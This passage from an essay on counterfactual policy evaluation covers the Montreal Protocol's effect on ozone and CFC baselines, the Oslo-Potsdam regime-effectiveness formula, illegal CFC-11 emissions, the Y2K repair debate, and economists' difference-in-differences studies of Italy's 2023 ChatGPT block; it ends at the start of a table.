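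There are good reasons to trust the physics. The model reproduces past measurements of ozone and chlorine well, and a simpler model with different chemistry and winds gave nearly the same losses after 2000, including the tropical collapse. The ozone layer also collapsed worldwide by the middle of the century in a third model, described in *"World avoided" simulations with the Whole Atmosphere Community Climate Model*. Newman and colleagues acknowledge some shortcuts. They took ocean temperatures from a forecast that left out the warming from the extra CFCs, so the lower atmosphere in their model is too cold, by very roughly a quarter of a degree in 2010, which is a small error compared with the losses they found.

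UV measurements offer another check. *Stratospheric ozone, UV radiation, and climate interactions*, a 2023 review by a United Nations panel, describes how McKenzie, Bernhard and colleagues (2019) compared readings from 17 mostly clean-air sites with two simulations. Between 1996 and 2018, UV levels at sites with long records changed little or not at all, which matches the simulation with the treaty but not the one without controls. The readings confirm that chlorine stayed low and that the models correctly simulate the effect on UV, but they can't show why chlorine stayed low.

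### From ozone to warming and cancer

CFCs are also strong greenhouse gases, and heavy UV exposure stunts plants, which then take up less carbon dioxide. Paul Young, Anna Harper and colleagues combined models of ozone, plant damage, the carbon cycle and climate in *The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink* (2021). They too assumed that CFC use would have grown by 3% a year, according to the UK Centre for Ecology & Hydrology's *Ban on CFCs protects plants ability to mitigate climate change* (2021). By the end of this century, the damage to plants alone could have added 115 to 235 parts per million of carbon dioxide to the air and 0.5 to 1.0°C of warming. Lancaster University's *Scientists reveal how landmark CFC ban gave planet fighting chance* (2021) gives the total extra warming by 2100 as 2.5°C. Most of the warming not caused by plant damage would have come from the CFCs'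 own greenhouse effect.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (2020) estimates that the treaty will prevent about 63 million cataracts and 443 million skin cancers, of which some 2.3 million would have been fatal. The estimate covers everyone born in the United States between 1890 and 2100, so many of the cases would occur in the next century, in people not yet born. It also compares the treaty with a world that never controls ozone-depleting chemicals. People often cite the figures without these two qualifications.

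These cancer figures depend on the longest chain of assumptions. Julia Lee-Taylor, who worked on the study behind them, told CTV News, in *International treaty signed in 1987 to save ozone layer*, that UV levels would have tripled by 2080 and that the health calculations "start to break down" after that, because nobody has ever lived in such conditions. People in that world would probably take action against CFCs, and they would surely spend less time in the sun, which would prevent some of the cancers but would be a serious loss in itself.

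Paul Young has similarly said of the catastrophe in his own simulation that "we can hope that we never would have reached" it (*Landmark CFC ban gave planet fighting chance against global warming*, Advanced Science News, 2021).

### Would anyone have emitted the CFCs?

Given the physics, severe ozone loss would have been close to certain if emissions had kept growing. The baseline risk is therefore roughly the probability that emissions would have kept growing without the Protocol, which atmospheric models cannot estimate.

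The modeller's choice of growth rate matters a lot because growth compounds. The table below shows how much the world would produce each year if production had grown steadily from 1974.

| Growth per year | Production in 2020 (1974 = 1) | Production in 2065 (1974 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 3% | 3.9 | 14.7 |
| 7% | 22 | 470 |

Newman and colleagues assumed growth of 3% a year, which seems cautious compared with the 12–17% annual growth in CFC production before 1974 and the roughly 7% used in the 1996 simulation. NASA explains that emissions were growing at 3% a year just before regulation in the late 1980s. But an industry is unlikely to grow at a constant rate for ninety years while the harm from its product becomes obvious.

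Newman and colleagues found a partial way around the problem. In their model, ozone falls roughly in proportion to the amount of chlorine in the stratosphere, so a reader who expects slower chlorine growth can assign the same losses to a later date. The 17% loss occurs at about 11.5 parts per billion of chlorine (counting bromine as its equivalent in chlorine), compared with 3.8 under the treaty. Someone who thinks chlorine would not have reached 11.5 until 2050 should expect a loss of about 17% in that year. This doesn't settle the political question of how fast chlorine would have grown without the treaty, but people who disagree about that can still use the same model.

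The starting date is a larger problem. The simulation departs from history in 1974, as though Molina and Rowland had never published their warning. The minimal-rewrite rule would keep the warning, the public reaction to it and the 1985 discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole, and would remove only the 1987 agreement. The gap between the simulation and our world therefore measures the combined effect of the science and the treaty.

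Some of that effect came well before the treaty. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and buyers were already turning away from them. World production of the two main CFCs fell for several years, then grew again in the 1980s as manufacturers found other uses, but by 1987 it had only returned to about its 1974 level. In the simulation, production is 47% higher by then. If 3% annual growth had resumed in 1987 from the real level, the simulated losses would arrive roughly a decade later.

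Murdoch and Sandler (1997) went further in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, arguing that the cuts countries made in the late 1980s look like what they would have done anyway. Protecting the ozone layer is a public good, because every country benefits from it whoever pays. If each country did what suited it, given what the others were doing, richer countries should cut more because they can afford more protection, and Murdoch and Sandler found this pattern. An earlier version, *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, reports that national income and two measures of national preferences explain most of the differences in cuts between countries.

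The history of DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, seems to support the view that the treaty formalized a change industry already wanted. DuPont announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, and it was well placed to sell the substitutes. Profits on CFCs were thin because any competent chemical firm could make them, while the substitutes were new and hard to copy.

The usual argument that regulation was needed is that the substitutes cost more, so few customers would buy them while CFCs were available. DuPont had looked for substitutes in the 1970s, largely stopped around 1980, when regulation began to look unlikely, and resumed the research when regulation became likely. Switching to substitutes was profitable because regulation was about to remove the cheaper CFCs from the market.

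Murdoch and Sandler's statistics have also been criticized. *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?* (Wagner 2009) showed that most of their emissions data were estimates rather than measurements, and that the estimates overstated the cuts that countries reported to the United Nations. The estimation method also seems to have assumed a link between cuts and national income, in which case finding that link in the data tells us nothing. *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol* (Murdoch and Sandler 2009) replied that governments had these figures at the time, so they were the right ones for studying governments' choices. That seems a fair point about what each government believed the others were doing, but it doesn't help much with the main issue, since the study was trying to explain the cuts themselves and some of those cuts may not have happened.

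Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared the emissions path they would expect with cooperation between countries to the path they would expect without it. They concluded that the treaty had an effect. But their study depends on a model of uncooperative behaviour, so they too had to guess the baseline.

Countries made some of these cuts before the treaty took effect in 1989, but the timing doesn't show whether they needed it. They might have acted without a treaty, or the coming treaty might already have been working, since governments had been negotiating for years and firms that expect a ban change their plans early.

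The sceptics could be right about the late 1980s and still be wrong about the ozone layer, because CFCs last so long. For CFC-11, one of the two main CFCs, natural processes remove only about 2% of the amount in the air each year, and in the late 1980s the world was adding about 6% a year. If emissions had stayed flat, the amount in the air would have kept rising until removal caught up, at about three times the late-1980s level. Keeping it at that level required cutting emissions by about two thirds. The original 1987 treaty required rich countries to cut by only half, and most of the reduction came from the amendments of the 1990s. So the claim that the treaty prevented serious ozone loss assumes only that the world would not have cut emissions by well over half without an agreement, rather than that emissions would have grown 3% a year for ninety years.

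Without the treaty, global use of ozone-depleting chemicals would probably have kept growing. Some rich countries would surely have gone on cutting, but the chemicals were cheap and useful, and poorer countries were just starting to buy refrigerators in large numbers. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which made it harder for production to move abroad (the problem of substitution). It also paid poorer countries to switch. The most extreme simulated results, such as the collapse of tropical ozone in the 2050s, are much less certain, because they assume the world would not have acted during decades of worsening sunburn.

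Researchers' training may influence their conclusions about whether treaties work, much as Tetlock found with experts on world politics. In *Effectiveness of international environmental regimes* (2011), Oran Young, a leading scholar of environmental governance (not the Paul Young of the climate study), observes that political scientists who do case studies tend to find that environmental treaties matter, while economists who do quantitative studies tend to doubt it. He suggests that the two professions' attitudes to government may be part of the reason.

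### Scoring a treaty against a guess

In the 1990s political scientists in Norway and Germany began to develop a formula, now called the Oslo-Potsdam solution, for reducing a treaty's effect to one number between 0 and 1:

(no-treaty outcome − actual outcome) / (no-treaty outcome − best joint outcome)

Suppose some countries would emit 100 units of a pollutant without a treaty and emit 40 with one, and the best level for all of them together is 20. The treaty has achieved 60 of a possible 80 units of reduction, so it scores 0.75. If the countries would have emitted only 60 units without the treaty, it has achieved 20 of a possible 40, and the score falls to 0.5 even though actual emissions are still 40.

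| Guessed emissions without the treaty | Cut credited to the treaty | Largest possible cut | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 160 | 180 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 60 | 80 | 0.75 |
| 60 | 20 | 40 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 10 | 30 | 0.33 |
| 40 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

The treaty's score falls faster as the guessed baseline gets lower. Halving the baseline from 200 to 100 lowers the score by 0.14, and halving it again to 50 lowers the score by a further 0.42. The guess matters most when the treaty's true contribution is modest, which is also when people are likely to argue about it.

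Sprinz and Helm (1999), in *The Effect of Global Environmental Regimes*, explain how to find the two ends of the scale for a global problem. Without a treaty, each country cuts its emissions until avoiding another tonne would cost more than the harm that tonne does to the country itself. In the best joint outcome, each country also counts the harm it does to others. The two ends are far apart for CFCs because the gases spread worldwide, so each country suffers only a small share of the damage it causes.

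Helm and Sprinz (2000), in *Measuring the Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes*, applied the formula to European agreements on air pollution. For sulphur, they asked officials, environmental groups and academics in ten countries what each country would have done without the agreement, and averaged the answers with those of a long-standing expert. The average estimate was that emissions would have fallen by 41% between 1980 and 1993 without the agreement. They fell by 49%, and Helm and Sprinz calculated that the best joint cut was 62%. They applied the formula to percentage cuts instead of emissions, which gives the same score, and the agreement scored 0.39.

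That calculation also depends on a guess about how quickly damage grows as pollution increases. Helm and Sprinz assumed that damage grows with the square of the excess pollution. If they had assumed that it grows in direct proportion, the best joint cut would have been 76% and the score 0.24. They considered that less realistic, but a reader who sees only "0.39" would not know that the score depends on this assumption.

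Helm and Sprinz also used the experts' answers to infer how much each government cared about pollution, and calculated the best joint outcome from that. If the experts misjudged what governments would have done alone, both ends of the scale are wrong.

The score also reveals little about how much the Montreal Protocol achieved. CFC production is now close to zero, and the best joint outcome presumably is too. If production is 2 units, the ideal is 0, and production without the treaty would have been 100, the treaty scores 0.98 and prevented 98 units. If production without the treaty would have been only 20, it scores 0.90 and prevented 18 units. A high score shows that little remains to be done, but estimates of how much the treaty prevented can differ fivefold and still produce high scores.

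Oran Young objected in *Inferences and Indices* (2001) that several outcomes may be stable without a treaty. If every country would cut pollution provided the others did, but none would cut alone, then everyone cutting and no one cutting are both stable, and it isn't clear which belongs in the formula. He also thought that assuming no cooperation at all gives a worst case, which makes the treaty look more effective than it is. Changes in population, technology and the economy also affect pollution, and a model of governments bargaining with each other omits most of them. People can reasonably disagree about what counts as the best joint outcome, and a treaty could score well while doing more harm than good through side effects that the formula leaves out.

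Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal, who support the formula, replied in *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness* (2003). They accepted that there can be several stable outcomes and that their models leave things out, but said that every theory in political science does the same and that Young had offered nothing better. They also pointed out that their experts knew how much countries were already cooperating before each agreement, so the baseline was not really a worst case. They argued that an inaccurate baseline can still show the direction of change. In the example above, suppose the treaty becomes stricter and emissions fall from 50 to 40. The score rises from 0.63 to 0.75 with a baseline of 100, and from 0.25 to 0.5 with a baseline of 60, so both baselines show that the stricter treaty did better.

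That defence works for comparing versions of a treaty, but judging whether a treaty prevented harm also requires knowing the level of the baseline. Young stuck to his position in *Determining Regime Effectiveness* (2003), rejecting the argument that a faulty measure is better than none. Hovi and colleagues replied in *Regime Effectiveness and the Oslo-Potsdam Solution* (2003) that their measure was imperfect but not fundamentally flawed, and that giving up on measurement was premature.

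Young seems right that a single score is misleading, but the formula still seems useful for thinking, as his opponents argue. In a footnote, Hovi and colleagues make the best suggestion in the exchange, which is to use the whole spread of the experts' guesses instead of their average. The case for a treaty is strong if it scores between 0.7 and 0.9 across all plausible baselines, but not if its scores range from 0 to 0.75, even if the average looks respectable.

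Comparing emissions before and after a treaty also relies on a guess, that emissions would not have changed without the treaty. For sulphur, that would credit the agreement with the whole 49% cut, although the experts thought 41 percentage points of it would have happened anyway. For CFCs, it would probably understate the treaty's effect, because production was growing in 1987.

### What happened when compliance lapsed

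Most arguments about what would have happened without a treaty depend on models or expert opinion, but occasionally part of a treaty stops working and people can observe the result. Since 2010, the Montreal Protocol has allowed essentially no new production of CFC-11 for uses that release it into the air. In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) reported that emissions were nevertheless rising.

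Scientists could detect new CFC-11 emissions by measuring the air, without relying on any country's reports. The atmosphere loses a known share of its CFC-11 each year, so if the total falls more slowly than that, new emissions must be making up the difference. If 2% of the gas disappears each year but the total falls by only 1%, new emissions must equal 1% of the total. Scientists expected some emissions because old foam and refrigerators still leak CFC-11. But the decline slowed after 2013, and *An unexpected rise in global CFC-11 emissions*, co-written by Matt Rigby, put the additional emissions at about 10,000 tonnes a year. The atmospheric scientist Ross Salawitch called the source "rogue production" in a report by the Associated Press (2018).

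Later measurements traced a large part of the rise to eastern China, where some manufacturers of insulating foam had gone back to CFC-11 because it was cheap. The Chinese government inspected factories and closed illegal production sites. By 2019 global emissions had dropped sharply, to near their level before the rise.

The illegal use of CFC-11 weakens the argument that substitutes had already made CFCs pointless. Some firms still preferred CFC-11 more than twenty years after the treaty, when substitutes had long been on the market, and they used it when they thought nobody would notice. Without a ban, firms like these would have had no reason to hide or limit their use, so they would probably have used more.

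The later fall in emissions is somewhat stronger evidence than the rise. Many things might have caused the rise, including a boom in demand for insulation. The fall came within about two years of the exposure and the inspections, which is hard to explain if enforcement made no difference.

But the extra emissions were only a few per cent of what the world released each year in the late 1980s, and they came largely from small foam makers in one region. They are weak evidence about whether DuPont or the American government would have gone back to CFCs, and a firm that cheats in a country with weak inspections may be a poor guide to how firms elsewhere would behave without a treaty.

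Montzka said in *Emissions of an ozone destroying chemical are rising again* (2018) that the harm to the ozone layer should be minor if someone soon found and controlled the source of the rising CFC-11 emissions, but that the recovery could otherwise face substantial delays. The amount of CFC-11 in the air kept falling throughout, so anyone watching only the total would have thought the treaty was still succeeding. People could detect the lapse only by comparing the decline with a forecast of how fast the total should have been falling.

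## The year 2000 computer problem

Illegal CFC-11 production in China showed what happens when a small part of a safeguard lapses. The year 2000 computer problem (Y2K) seems to offer a much larger test, because whole countries and millions of small firms prepared less than others for the same deadline.

### The fault and the repairs

For decades programmers stored years as two digits, so 1960 became 60. Memory was expensive, and few of them expected their programs to still be in use in 2000. In that year, a program that calculated ages by subtracting the birth year from the current year would compute 00 − 60 for someone born in 1960 and give an age of −60 instead of 40. A program that sorted records by date would put January 2000 before December 1999.

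Some faults appeared before 2000. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) describes a 104-year-old American who was invited to join a class of four-year-olds in 1992 because her birth year was recorded as "88". Martyn Thomas had led Deloitte & Touche's international Y2K work. The firm's clients first had to list every system they owned. They could then expand years to four digits, which meant also changing every connected program and file. A cheaper repair was "windowing", which made a program read 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and other numbers as years in the 1900s. This only postponed the fault until the window ran out. Many firms bought new systems instead.

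Brown and Campbell of the US Commerce Department estimated American spending at about $100 billion, or $365 per resident, in *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States* (1999). Estimates for the whole world range from $200 billion to more than $500 billion. Even the cost of Y2K depends on what people would have spent anyway. John Koskinen, who coordinated the effort for the White House, said in an interview, *What Happened to Y2K?* (Office of International Information Programs, 2000), that many companies replaced old systems they would have replaced within two or three years regardless. Part of the money therefore paid for ordinary modernisation a little early.

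In *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem counted hundreds of faults since 1 January, none of which had caused serious disruption. About 800 slot machines in Delaware shut down. A South Korean court summoned 170 people to appear in January 1900. Thomas adds that a faulty Y2K repair left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours.

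Koskinen argued that the repairs worked. He said the New York Stock Exchange could not have opened on 3 January 2000 if people had done nothing more after early 1998. The Australian economist Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, concludes that the repairs prevented only fairly minor problems and that most of the money was wasted. Quiggin had argued publicly in 1999 that the danger was exaggerated, so he had a forecast to defend, while Koskinen had a programme to defend.

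A quiet night could mean that the repairs worked or that the threat was exaggerated, just as a quiet year is weak evidence about whether a company's pause prevented harm. Koskinen thought it ironic that the hard work of fixing the problem led people to doubt it had been serious. Successful preparation does remove the failures that would have shown it was necessary. But Quiggin notes that managers who recommended full repair ran little risk, since they could always credit a quiet outcome to their work, while those who recommended waiting risked blame and, especially in the United States, a lawsuit.

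### The sceptical argument

Quiggin's case is better than "nothing happened, so there was no danger", because he compares places that prepared to different degrees. It has three premises:

- Some countries, small firms and public bodies prepared late or did very little.
- If preparation was what prevented failures, they should have suffered far more than the well prepared.
- They did not.

Italy is his main evidence for the claim about late preparation. Its official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and the body's head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. In November a British group, Taskforce 2000, advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around New Year. Eastern Europe and poorer countries did almost nothing. In the United States, surveys indicated that many of the 23 million small businesses weren't ready.

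According to the official account of the danger, date faults were everywhere, including in the chips inside lifts and fax machines, and somebody had to find and fix each one. If so, an unprepared country with plenty of computers should have had widespread failures. Quiggin adds that countries relying on old mainframe programs should have fared worst.

Italy had no disaster, and few schools or small firms had trouble when they reopened in January. The President's Council, which Koskinen chaired, suggested that small firms had fixed faults quickly without reporting them. Quiggin replies that this describes a successful "fix on failure" strategy, which means waiting for something to break and then repairing it.

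He also thinks the evidence was clear by mid-1999. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would occur during 1999, as programs began to handle future dates. That implies about twice as many in 2000. He argues that because nobody reported a failure of a critical system in 1999, the best estimate for 2000 was also zero, even without further repairs.

This is a reasonable argument for easing off late in 1999, but the estimate of zero is less certain than it looks. If failures were independent and the expected number in 1999 was three, there was still a 5% chance of seeing none, and doubling three gives six expected critical failures in 2000. The programs that handled future dates in 1999 were also mostly financial, so they are a poor guide to industrial controllers that use only today's date. Gartner expected failures in those controllers to spike at New Year.

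### How unprepared was Italy?

Some failures never became public. The Senate committee found that 32 countries had reported no incidents to the official international website, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries. The committee's own list includes computer failures in courthouses in Naples and Venice, and a court in Bari whose system erased its data for 1999. It also reported faults at more than 15% of small businesses in France, against about 5% of private firms in Britain, which had a much larger official programme. This difference hints that preparation helped, but the surveys covered different kinds of firm and the committee could not check every report. Under-reporting explains only the missing small failures, such as payroll errors, because a country can't hide a large one like a national blackout.

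Italy also did more than its critics thought. Sceptics often quoted £1.6 million as its government's spending, but according to Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?*, that was only the running cost of the coordination office. Thomas reproduces estimates that Italy spent $2.5 billion in 1999 alone and the United States $34 billion. Per telephone line, a rough stand-in for the number of computers, Italy spent $97 and the United States $195. Italy therefore spent about half as much, which makes it a poor example of a country that did not prepare.

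Bulgaria is a better example for the sceptics. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), set up with United Nations backing, calculated that Bulgaria spent $2 on the same index and Sweden $318. The only Bulgarian fault on the senators' list is that some internet servers were unavailable shortly after midnight.

The usual reply is that poorly prepared places depended less on computers. Koskinen said that power and telephone systems in most developing countries still ran on analogue controls, which don't depend on the year. That may well explain Bulgaria's experience. Quiggin calls the explanation absurd for Italy, and he seems right, since Italian banks, offices and telephone companies all relied on computers.

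A better explanation for why Italy had few problems is that it used repairs made by others. Software companies sent corrected versions of their products to customers everywhere, often free, so a firm could receive the repair through a routine update. Motorola paid for overtime support that kept Italian paging and radio networks running over New Year, according to *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse*.

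Late starters could also use what early ones had learned. After about a year of testing, engineers found that lifts would work normally, so nobody who started later had to check them. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that about 83 used dates and only three or so of those would malfunction. Finding those three was expensive, but a company with the same equipment could ask which ones they were. The price of repairing business software also fell. It was $1 to $2 per line of code in 1996, and experts expected more than $4 by 1998, but automated tools reduced it to a few cents.

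Quiggin has two answers to this. One is that copying shouldn't have worked if engineers really needed to check vast numbers of individual devices. This is a good objection to the official account, which greatly overestimated how many devices would fail. In late 1998 experts expected 2–3% of embedded chips to fail, but by the last quarter of 1999 tests pointed to 0.001%.

He also answers that if copying worked so well, Australia should have copied too. Australia probably could have saved money that way, but only because the Americans had not waited. Large banks had millions of lines of code and needed years to repair them, and Koskinen thought they would never have finished if everyone had started in 1999. Italy's experience is evidence only about what happens when one country waits while others make repairs, not about what would have happened if every country had waited.

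### Why the two groups can look alike

Spillover can hide much of the benefit of preparing. In an invented example, 100 firms prepare and 100 do nothing. If nobody anywhere made repairs, 40 firms in each group would lose a system they can't operate without. The prepared firms' repairs protect them completely. But when they find a fault in a commercial program, they tell the vendor, who sends the corrected version to all its customers, including some of the unprepared firms.

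| Share of the benefit reaching unprepared firms | Failures among 100 prepared firms | Failures among 100 unprepared firms | Difference between the groups | Failures actually prevented in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 50% | 0 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| 90% | 0 | 4 | 4 | 76 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 |

As the repairs protect more firms, the difference between the groups shrinks. If the repairs protect every firm, they prevent 80 failures, but the comparison shows no effect, as it would if the bug had been harmless. Difference-in-differences, which compares how each group changes over time, has the same problem because the repairs protect both groups.

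The small difference in the table is still useful for some decisions. When 90% of the benefit spreads to other firms, a single firm that prepares lowers its own chance of failure by only four percentage points, because the other firms' preparation already gives it most of the protection. Its manager might sensibly decide not to prepare. A government that used the same figure to decide whether any firm should prepare would underestimate the benefit by a factor of ten.

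### Where the repairs did not reach

To tell whether the bug was harmless or a shared repair prevented the harm, we need cases that the repair missed. Some arose by accident, when firms failed to install an available upgrade. Shops that skipped a free update to their CyberCash card software charged customers more than once. A small trucking firm in Portland could not open its accounts. In Kazakhstan, the systems controlling air conditioning and lifts in government buildings failed. The bug was clearly real, but most of these failures were nuisances that people could fix in hours or days, as Quiggin would predict.

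A hospital in Sheffield had a much worse fault. From January 2000, its software got the ages of pregnant women wrong and so underestimated their chance of having a baby with Down's syndrome. The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening* reports that about 150 women were wrongly told they were at low risk. Four of them gave birth to babies with Down's syndrome, and two others had late abortions. Staff noticed odd results but assumed the mix of women had changed, and the fault was only discovered in a routine audit in May.

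This case shows a weakness in "fix on failure". The strategy works when a failure is obvious and people can undo the damage, as with a frozen cash register. The Sheffield program kept running and gave plausible answers for more than four months, so nobody knew it needed fixing.

Engineers also gathered evidence before 2000 by setting clocks forward on systems they had not yet repaired. When a Swedish nuclear operator tried this in 1998, the computers failed to recognise the date and shut the reactor down. At a Chrysler factory in 1997, the security system stopped letting anyone in or out. Los Angeles County estimated that about 60% of its computerised systems would have stopped. People who had worked on the repairs were inclined to remember the alarming results, and the reactor's shutdown was a safe failure. Still, these tests show directly what the unrepaired machines would have done, which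 comparisons between countries cannot.

### Repairing critical systems and repairing everything

Italy made only limited repairs, which foreign experts thought inadequate, but as Quiggin himself notes, it concentrated them on critical systems. Comparing Italy with the United States or Australia therefore mostly compares repairing critical systems with trying to repair nearly everything. Italy had few problems at the New Year, which suggests that repairing the critical systems was enough, at least for a country that could use patches developed elsewhere. This provides almost no evidence about what would have happened if banks and power companies had done nothing.

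Quiggin has never argued for doing nothing, and in 2005 he recommended vigorous repair of the few systems that an organisation can't run without, and "fix on failure" for the rest. In *Y2K*, written 25 years after the event, he called the work on those essential systems in large organisations a success. He objected to the other work, including advice to a government board he sat on to check that its microwave ovens were compliant. Koskinen accepted that some consultants had sold people things they didn't need.

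People still dispute how much of the money went on unnecessary work, and nobody has good figures. Quiggin points out that Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion, yet its government published only a 17-page report afterwards and did not try to weigh costs against benefits. The Senate committee judged the American effort justified, but it based that judgment on the evidence available in 1998 and early 1999, before the low failure rate for chips was known. That seems fair for the early spending on testing, because testing revealed that most chips were harmless. The same reasoning is a weaker defence of continuing to check equipment such as fax machines in December 1999.

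With the cheaper strategy, it is hard to decide which systems are critical. Banks and power stations are obvious choices, but in 1999 few people would have thought to include a program that adjusted blood-test results for a mother's age.

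## Italy's 2023 block on ChatGPT and the synthetic control method

Italy was a poor test of the Y2K repairs because it benefited from other countries' work, but its 2023 block on ChatGPT gave economists a much cleaner comparison. For four weeks, people in Italy could not use OpenAI's chatbot without disguising their location, while people in France, Spain and Austria used it as usual. Economists measured the difference with methods they also use to study taxes and tobacco laws. Nearly everything they measured was a possible harm from the block rather than the protection its supporters had claimed.

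### What the regulator ordered

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis, such as consent, to process personal data, and it has to tell people what it does with the data. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, enforces these rules. On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations (Chiara, 2025). OpenAI fixed the bug, but the Garante read about the leak in the press and opened an investigation. On 30 March its president issued an urgent order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy.

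The leak was only one of the reasons for the block. According to the English announcement, reproduced in Otto Schmidt's *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA*, OpenAI gave people no information about the data it collected and seemed to have no legal basis for gathering so much to train its models. ChatGPT also got facts about people wrong. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), the regulator's final decision, adds that OpenAI had no way of checking users' ages. The service was meant for people over 13, and younger children might have received unsuitable answers.

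The order did not require OpenAI to switch ChatGPT off. OpenAI chose to comply by blocking users in Italy, according to the legal newsletter IRIS Merlin, and told the Garante at once that it wanted to cooperate. After a video meeting with the company's managers, the Garante offered terms in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). If OpenAI met seven conditions by 30 April, the regulator would suspend its order. OpenAI had to:

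- publish a notice explaining how it used people's data for training, and show it to users before they signed up;
- let people object to this use, whether or not they used ChatGPT;
- correct or delete false information about people on request;
- stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data;
- ask Italian users their age.

OpenAI also had to run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May and submit a plan for proper age checks by 31 May.

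ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* lists the changes OpenAI had made by then, including a longer privacy policy, an online form for opting out of training, and a way to have inaccurate information erased. Returning Italian users saw a "welcome back" page with links to the new notices.

In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. It found, among other things, that the company had not reported the March leak to it and had not run the information campaign properly. In March 2026 a civil court in Rome annulled the decision (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). The judge held that the case should have passed to Ireland's regulator in February 2024, when that regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish office as its European base. According to a law firm's summary, ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the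 Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), the court did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the rules. The ruling is therefore no evidence either way about the harm the 2023 order was meant to stop.

### Did the order protect anyone?

Supporters can claim that the order protected Italians' privacy during the block and that it won lasting concessions. The Garante made the second claim itself when it said, in a statement reported by ANSA (2023), that OpenAI had introduced its new measures "in compliance with the Authority's requests".

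Matteo Salvini, a deputy prime minister of Italy, criticized the block. He called ChatGPT a work tool for many young people and companies, and warned that Italy would fall behind the rest of Europe. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) quotes these remarks. *Theorizing the regulation of generative AI* (Gualdi and Cordella) argues that the regulators did not understand what was distinctive about the technology and so produced a flawed rule.

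The claim about concessions is the stronger of the two. OpenAI asked for a meeting four days after the order, and the changes it made by 28 April closely match the Garante's list. The "welcome back" page is hard to explain any other way. But OpenAI might have offered an opt-out form later without the Italian order, since French, Spanish and German authorities announced investigations on 11, 13 and 24 April that could have led to the same change.

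The French and Spanish authorities may have acted only because Italy did. Without the Italian order, their investigations might not have happened either, and in that case the backups would be weaker than they look. It seems safe to say that the order brought the changes forward by some weeks or months. Nobody has good evidence about whether OpenAI would otherwise have made them within, say, two years.

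The claim that the block prevented privacy harm while it lasted is partly true by definition. If the harm was that OpenAI processed Italians' conversations without a legal basis, blocking Italian users stopped most of that harm for four weeks. The block did not prevent the March leak, which had already happened, or remove anyone's data from models OpenAI had already trained.

Comparing Italy with its neighbours would not help much here because of spillover. OpenAI gave the opt-out form to users across Europe and extended some of its changes beyond Europe, so Italy and France improved at about the same time. Economists have studied other outcomes.

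### Difference-in-differences

A simple before-and-after comparison of, for example, Italian programmers' output could misstate the block's effect, because the first full week of the block ended with Good Friday and people may slow down before a holiday. Comparing Italian with French programmers during the block could also mislead, because the two groups' output may already have differed before it began.

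Difference-in-differences combines both comparisons. It takes the change in the treated group and subtracts the change in an untreated group over the same period:

(treated after − treated before) − (untreated after − untreated before)

Suppose that 20% of Italian programmers publish some code on a typical day before the block and 18% do during it, while in France the share rises from 22% to 23%. If we look only at Italy, the block seems to have reduced the share by 2 percentage points. If we look only at the period of the block, Italy is 5 points behind France. The formula subtracts France's change from Italy's, which gives −2 − 1, or −3 points. This removes any permanent difference between the countries and the effect of anything that affects both equally, such as Easter.

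The method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the policy, which economists call parallel trends. Nobody can observe this directly, but researchers can check whether the groups changed by similar amounts before the policy. They can also run a placebo test, repeating the calculation for a time or place without the policy. If large effects appear there too, the policy's estimated effect may be noise.

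### Two papers on Italian programmers

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) applies this method to users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compares 1,786 users in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France, and reports that Italian developers' output fell by about 50% in the first two business days of the block and then recovered. The paper is dated 20 April, eight days before ChatGPT returned.

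This result is based on a small number of releases, the measure of output used here. A release is a finished version of a program that a developer publishes for others to install. Among users who listed a company or other organisation on their profile, 2.4% published a release on an average day, and the block lowered this by an estimated 1.2 percentage points. Italy had about 960 such users, so over two days one would expect about 46 occasions on which one of them published a release. The estimated effect of the block was to reduce that by roughly 23. The margin of error runs from a fall of about a tenth to a fall of about nine tenths.

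Kreitmeir and Raschky also measured three broader kinds of activity, and looked at users with and without an organisation in two separate periods. Only one of the resulting 16 estimates was clearly different from zero. If the block had no effect and the 16 tests were independent, there would still be a 56% chance that at least one passed the usual 5% threshold. The tests overlap, so that figure is rough. The researchers had a reason to prefer releases as a measure, since a program has to work before anyone can release it. But an isolated result needs confirmation from a larger sample.

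The study included a placebo test on GitHub activities where a chatbot is no help, such as adding a member to a project. These activities didn't change, which makes it less likely that something else disrupted Italian programmers that week, but the fall in releases could still have been due to chance.

Their second paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, replaces the first and reaches a very different conclusion.

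| | 2023 paper | 2024 paper |
|---|---|---|
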